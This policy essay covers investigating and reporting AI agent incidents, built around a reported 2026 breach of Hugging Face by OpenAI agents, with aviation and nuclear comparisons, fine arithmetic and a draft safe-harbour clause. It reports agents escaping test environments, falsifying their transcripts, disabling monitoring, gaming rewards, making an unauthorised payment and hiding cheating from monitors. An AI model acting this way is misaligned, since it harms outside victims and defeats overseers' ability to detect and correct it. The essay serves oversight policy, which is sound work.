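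METR had said in July that such investigations should establish what motives drove the misbehaviour and how training and deployment had produced them, but its own inquiry covered only the motives. OpenAI's explanation, reported in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), was that agents in some training runs had received rewards after exploiting their surroundings instead of using the intended tools. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company had hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. But METR's team hadn't seen that report before publication and had no remit to confirm it. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a critical review, says the report quotes almost none of the models' or employees' reasoning, so outsiders have little evidence for testing the explanation.

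An air-accident investigator works on very different terms. In the US, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes, and Ortega describes its powers.

| | METR's team at OpenAI | The NTSB after a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Right to investigate | OpenAI's permission | A power in law |
| Records | Transcripts that OpenAI supplied | Full access to flight logs and maintenance records |
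| People | Conversations that OpenAI arranged | Power to interview relevant staff |
| The machine | Could not query the main model | Goes to the accident site |
| Questions | Limited by agreement | The causes of the accident |

OpenAI could also redact METR's report. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. One reader argued that a team can't be independent if its future access depends on a company's goodwill, and called for "NTSB-level access". The criticism describes the arrangement fairly, although the team clearly disclosed its limits and its findings were unflattering to OpenAI.

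The NTSB finds the causes of accidents but can't make rules. The Federal Aviation Administration decides what airlines must change. After the crash of Colgan Air flight 3407, for example, it raised the experience required of co-pilots to 1,500 flight hours. This division suits AI well, because a regulator that had approved a developer's framework wouldn't also decide whether the framework had caused an accident. CSET also recommends an independent investigation agency for AI, and GovAI would require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Drafters would have to define which events are serious enough. Stolen weights, a death, or an agent entering an outside organisation's systems would be sensible starting points.

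An AI investigator would need the power to rerun a preserved model and change one condition at a time, which crash investigators can't do with a wrecked aircraft. Giving the same model only solvable tasks, for instance, would help show how much the impossible ones had contributed to the incident. METR's team couldn't do this with the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that even its own researchers had no access. Restricting access to a dangerous model is reasonable, but the law should let investigators run it in a sealed environment.

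### Logs, and actions traceable to one agent

GovAI recommends that governments specify what data developers must preserve. Without such a rule, developers can destroy evidence by following good security practice. For example, the October guidance advises them to run agents on single-use infrastructure where possible. This stops one agent from leaving things behind for another, but it may also erase the record of what each agent did. Developers should therefore copy the logs elsewhere before they delete the machine.

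The falsified transcripts show that investigators need to compare an agent's transcript with a second record that the agent can't access, such as the traffic through a network gateway. They also need the model version, the instructions and test settings, the alerts that monitoring tools raised, and a record of how staff responded to each alert. Without a record of the staff response on June 27, nobody could have established that OpenAI's staff saw the alert and let the evaluation continue.

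Developers have to keep logs long enough to cover incidents that are discovered late. OpenAI, for example, took weeks to find the Medicare breach. But keeping everything for years would be expensive and would mean storing a great deal of private conversation. A rule could require developers to keep agents' logs for at least, say, six months, and to preserve all relevant records as soon as they suspect an incident. Preserving these records also matters for other inquiries. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the breach in the same week that METR's report came out.

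GovAI also calls for more reliable attribution, which means tracing an action to the agent responsible. In the Hugging Face case, hundreds of agents used a method that one had designed, and the agent that set up the message board handed its work to another with a larger budget. Unless investigators can trace actions to individual agents, they can't tell whether the behavior spread from one faulty run to the rest or the whole model tends to behave this way. The first problem would require better isolation between agents, and the second would require retraining.

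The developer could give every run its own identity and credentials, and have the gateway label each outgoing request with that identity. The agent shouldn't add the label itself, because an agent that steals credentials could also use another run's identity. A victim would need a version of the label that identifies the developer and a contact. With that label, Hugging Face could have called OpenAI on the day it noticed the intrusion. An agent that escaped without passing through the gateway would send unlabeled requests, so victims would still need a public desk to call.

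### Checking that the fixes work

OpenAI says it now examines its agents' written reasoning, tool use and actions much more closely, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). These changes are sensible, but METR's inquiry excluded them, so the public has mainly the company's word that they work. GovAI recommends requiring developers to plan how they will fix a failure, with someone checking that they do and sharing the lessons across the industry.

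A plan is easier to check if each fix has a named person, a date and a test. For an escape, the test could recreate the original conditions in a sealed network to check whether the agents get out again or the alarm now stops the run. It should also vary those conditions, since a developer could otherwise train its model to behave well only in the original ones. Officials should also ask how the developer removed the bad behaviour. If the developer penalises a model for writing about cheating but still rewards the results of cheating, the model may learn to cheat without mentioning it, and the monitoring that OpenAI has just strengthened would be less likely to catch it.

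In the nuclear industry, follow-up to an incident can take years and involve close supervision. After a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began a research programme that led to new fire-safety rules only in 1980. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, it placed at least two staff at every plant. An AI authority is unlikely to need on-site staff after a minor incident. But if a developer misses the deadline for a fix, or the same failure happens again, sending inspectors to its offices would be a proportionate next step.

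## Getting developers to report early and truthfully

Investigators can examine logs only if they learn that an incident happened, and often only the developer knows. A developer that reports an incident may be giving evidence to plaintiffs, regulators and journalists. If it stays quiet, perhaps nobody will ever connect the incident to its model. Lawmakers can encourage honest reporting by making it less risky or by making silence riskier.

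### OpenAI's disclosure record

On September 5, 2026, OpenAI promised a framework for reporting incidents like its agents' takeover of the German wiki, which researchers led by the Nightingale Collective had documented the day before (SiliconANGLE (2026), *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*). The company said it had chosen not to disclose the takeover because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared" (Engadget, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). Eleven days after the promise, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and began introducing an internal process for reporting safety issues (Fried and Sabin (2026), *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

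By October 16, OpenAI's public list had 19 entries. Most of the events happened in May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed them months later, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). The table compares two of those entries with the wiki and the Hugging Face breach.

| Incident | When it happened | When OpenAI noticed | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
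| Agents breach Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 19 | July 16, from Hugging Face; OpenAI admitted its role on July 21 |
| Agents take over a German wiki | From mid-May | Weeks before disclosure, according to Reuters | By September 4, from outside researchers |
| Model makes an unauthorised payment from a cryptocurrency wallet it found | June 26 | September | Mid-October |
| Automated grader tries to upload fraudulent reports on an evaluation | October 6 | Not stated | By October 16 |

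OpenAI spoke up about the Hugging Face breach within two days of noticing it, when the victim had already announced it. OpenAI took weeks to speak up about the wiki incident, which no outsider had yet connected to the company. The breach was also much more serious, so the difference doesn't prove that OpenAI spoke up sooner because it feared exposure.

Slow detection caused much of the delay. In mid-October, OpenAI added four incidents from June to its list, three of which it had not known about until August or September. As with the Medicare breach, a deadline that starts at discovery would not have helped. OpenAI says it has since extended its monitoring to all evaluations and all reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models practise tasks for rewards. The October grader incident, which became public within ten days, suggests much faster disclosure is possible.

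### How large a fine would need to be

Suppose reporting an incident would cost a developer *R* in lawsuits, lost customers and staff time. If the developer stays silent, somebody may still expose the incident, with probability *p*. The developer would then bear similar costs, *D*, plus a fine, *F*. Financially, silence is cheaper unless *p*(*F* + *D*) is at least *R*, so the fine must be at least *R*/*p* − *D*.

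The next table uses invented figures. Exposure costs the developer $20 million, and so does reporting without a safe harbour. A safe harbour that removes some of the legal consequences cuts the cost of reporting to $10 million.

| Chance of exposure | Fine needed without a safe harbour | Fine needed with one |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $60 million | $20 million |
| 50% | $20 million | None |
| 90% | $2.2 million | None |

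Real companies also care about their staff's trust and about whether people get hurt, and they can't calculate these probabilities precisely. Still, the example shows why a fine that looks large may deter little when exposure is unlikely.

California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, the same as New York's for a first violation. In this example, that fine would be enough only if the chance of exposure were above 95%. For a company just above the laws' $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. A developer with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in that much in less than an hour. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would cost the same developer $300 million.

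Higher fines could make some delays worse. If the penalty for reporting late is the same as the penalty for never reporting, a company that has missed its deadline has little reason to come forward. The fine for lateness should therefore rise with each day but stay well below the fine for concealment.

### The first year of Swiss reporting

Switzerland introduced a reporting duty first and fines later. Since April 1, 2025, operators of critical infrastructure, such as energy suppliers and local authorities, have had to report cyberattacks within 24 hours of discovering them. They have 14 days to complete the report, according to the Swiss NCSC's *Obligation to report cyberattacks on critical infrastructure comes into force*. Fines of up to 100,000 francs became possible that October.

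The Swiss agency received 164 reports in the first six months (Swiss NCSC's *Six-month reporting obligation for cyberattacks on critical infrastructures* (2025)). Swissinfo's *Almost one attack a day reported on critical Swiss infrastructures* gives a total of 325, apparently for the first twelve months. If so, the agency received about 161 in the six months after fines began, nearly as many as before.

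Operators may have been complying already, or the fines may have been too small to matter. The number of attacks may have changed, and nobody knows how many went unreported. The agency said operators had reported within 24 hours but gave no percentage, so the effect of fines on punctuality is also unknown.

The Swiss figures suggest that the workload is manageable, since one agency can read a report a day. They are weaker evidence that AI developers will report honestly, because a developer may have to report that its own product attacked somebody else, while a Swiss power company reports that somebody attacked it.

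### How aviation protects people who report

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly survived. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

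The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the receipt of reports. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System works like this:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller or other aviation worker sends NASA a report with their name and contact details on a detachable strip.
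2. NASA's analysts read the report and may call the person for more details.
3. NASA returns the strip with a date stamp, which proves when the person filed.
4. The analysts remove identifying details, warn the FAA or industry about urgent hazards, and add the report to a public database.

The FAA has agreed not to use these reports to punish people. If it learns about a violation in another way, it can still record it, but it will not fine the person or suspend their licence if they reported the event to NASA within ten days. The violation must have been unintentional, and the FAA must not have found the person responsible for another in the previous five years. The protection excludes accidents, crimes and cases that show a lack of competence, and NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities.

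This arrangement gives up some punishment in return for information. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* studied nine safety-critical industries and found that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability, because fear of fines discourages the voluntary reports needed for learning. It suggests running a separate system for each purpose. The FAA has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers.

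### Removing names when there are only a few companies

Removing names from incident reports hides their source less well in AI than in aviation. Thousands of flights land every day, so a report about a misread chart could come from almost anyone, but only a few companies train frontier models. If an authority removed OpenAI's name from a report about hundreds of agents breaking into a model-sharing platform, readers in the industry would still know whose agents they were.

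Anonymity may still work for minor events that happen at several companies, such as a model cheating on a test. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes only two incidents that companies shared anonymously, both during an assessment in February and March 2026, but the companies might not have shared them under their own names.

Removing names from reports would do more for employees. An engineer who dismissed an alert has personal reasons to keep quiet, but would be hard to identify if hundreds of others might have dismissed it. But AI engineers have no government licence to lose, so they would instead need protection from their employer, which the aviation system doesn't provide.

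The FAA's separate voluntary disclosure programme, which doesn't rely on anonymity, is a better model for companies. An airline that discovers it has broken a safety rule can avoid a civil penalty if the breach was unintentional and the airline tells the FAA before the agency finds out. It must also stop the violation immediately and agree a lasting fix.

### What a safe harbour could cover

GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours for AI incidents. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt and Brass propose combining protection from liability with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. For a voluntary scheme, they suggest something like a bond, which developers would pay before joining and get back gradually as they took part in good faith. This would make withdrawal costly without anyone having to win a court case, though someone would still have to judge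 whether developers were acting in good faith.

A clause based on the airline programme might read:

1. If a developer reports an event by the deadline, the authority may not fine it for the event, and nobody may use the report as evidence against it in a civil case.
2. The developer loses this protection if it:
   - (a) left out or misstated an important fact it knew;
   - (b) caused the event deliberately, or had ignored a warning of the same failure;
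   - (c) fails to carry out the fix it agreed with the authority.
3. This clause does not prevent a criminal prosecution, a court order to stop a continuing danger, or a claim based on evidence other than the report.

Paragraph 3 matters to victims because a company whose servers were damaged by an AI agent could still sue, using its own logs or the developer's logs obtained through the court. It would only lose the convenience of quoting the developer's admission.

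The clause could still shield careless companies. A developer might report the same kind of escape every month and rely on the reports to avoid any penalty. The exception for ignored warnings should prevent that if the authority compares each report with earlier ones. A pilot with an expiry date would let legislators check whether developers were reporting earlier and more completely before making the protection permanent.

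### California's lawsuit and the federal inquiry

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and similar incidents. He relies on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, and alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. He didn't base the case on a failure to report, since state officials had already said that the breach fell below the reporting threshold.

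Some of the evidence came from OpenAI. The company told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), or 28, according to Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026). According to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), Bonta also cites OpenAI's statement that agents had disabled monitoring and its published finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

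A lawyer at another developer might conclude that publishing less is safest. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, adds to the pressure. On October 14, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic document demands of more than 50 pages each, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The demands reportedly cover security incidents and safeguards as well as marketing materials. If a developer advertises secure testing and then reports an escape, investigators can compare the two statements.

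Yet the lawsuit also shows the limits of relying on goodwill. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. No court has tested these claims yet, and the figure of more than 80 incidents may include minor ones. But if the count is roughly right, about two-thirds of the incidents were missing from the public list, and the total emerged only after the state began investigating.

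The sample safe harbour would not have blocked most of this case. OpenAI's staff saw warnings before the attack on Hugging Face, so the company would probably have lost protection for the breach. It would have had no protection for incidents it hadn't reported or for misleading advertising. The clause might have protected the company for something like the October grader incident, if it had promptly told the authority.

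Developers would also need a reliable record of when they first suspected an incident, because protection depends on reporting by the deadline. For example, Bonta says OpenAI claims to have realised it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack, while OpenAI says in its technical report that it detected suspicious activity on July 19 and informed Hugging Face the next day.

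Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If a court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the total would be $400,000. California courts can instead count violations by the number of people misled, which could produce a far larger sum. Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender profits and change its practices.

A state safe harbour couldn't protect a developer from the FTC or from other states. Only Congress could offer nationwide protection. Until it does, a state can keep a report confidential and promise not to use it in its own penalty cases, but the developer's lawyers will still worry about how others could use it.

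### Reports that don't depend on the developer

In the earlier example, raising the chance of exposure from 25% to 90% reduced the necessary fine from $60 million to $2.2 million. Employees, victims, outside testers and assessors can make exposure more likely.

#### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal incidents that leave no trace outside the company. California protects staff whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. Large developers must give these staff an anonymous internal channel for reports.

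This law protects only a narrow group, which might not include a contractor or a network engineer who notices an agent leaving its test environment. The danger must also be extreme, so an employee who reported 20 false visa applications might have no protection. A drafter could cover anyone who works for the developer and protect good-faith reports of any event the developer has to report. Whistleblowers may misunderstand what they see, for example by mistaking a planned test for an escape, so officials should check an account with the developer before treating it as fact, but they must not reveal who gave it.

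#### Victims and outside testers

Reports from outsiders can also fill in details. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* describes a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife in which one central system supplied most of the reports, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that others had filed. An AI authority could similarly combine a victim's network records with a developer's account of what its agent was trying to do.

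However, victims can't report what they don't notice, and they may blame the wrong company. A developer can also stop inviting testers who report incidents. A law could protect victims and testers from retaliation and override any contract that forbids them to tell the authority about a reportable incident.

#### Assessors inside the company

An assessor working on site at the developer could see alerts as they arrived, instead of reconstructing them weeks later as METR's team did at OpenAI. This would help most with internal incidents, which have no outside victim. The government evaluators proposed in the SAFE AI Act would work on site in this way.

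Assessors have reason to soften bad news if the developer pays them, chooses what they see or can end the arrangement. Even government inspectors may grow too friendly with the staff around them, which is one reason the US nuclear regulator limits how long its resident inspectors stay at one plant. A law should let assessors report directly to the authority if the developer misses a deadline, and prevent the developer from removing them for doing so. Employees may respond by discussing awkward matters where the assessor can't hear, so whistleblower protection is still needed.

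### Developers that the duty could miss

A common objection to a reporting duty is that it burdens the companies that already disclose a good deal and misses the rest. METR's list shows how uneven disclosure is. Of its 24 incidents from public sources, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the documents a company publishes about a new model, and the other three came from an OpenAI blog post. These counts don't establish that Anthropic's models misbehave most, because the company may simply have described more of what it found.

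One reason to make the reporting duty apply to every frontier developer is that voluntary disclosure leaves the most open company with the worst-looking record. But even under a universal duty, a company that barely monitors its models would have little to report. An authority should therefore be able to ask a developer with no reports what it monitors, and to penalise it for inadequate monitoring as well as for failing to report.

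Makers of open-weight models are harder to cover. They can report what happens in their own tests, and they know when they release a model with dangerous abilities. But a 72-hour deadline for reporting misuse would rarely apply to them, because they have no logs of the copies that other people run.

The duty to report should therefore fall on whoever can see the incident. A cloud company that hosts an open-weight model can report an attack it finds on its servers, and a business that runs one as an agent can report that the agent broke into another company. The developer should report dangerous capabilities before it releases the weights, since it can't recall them afterwards. If the developer is based abroad and ignores the law, officials may be able to require reports from the domestic cloud companies that offer its models. Officials would still depend on victims' reports to learn of a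 criminal who runs a copy on a private machine.
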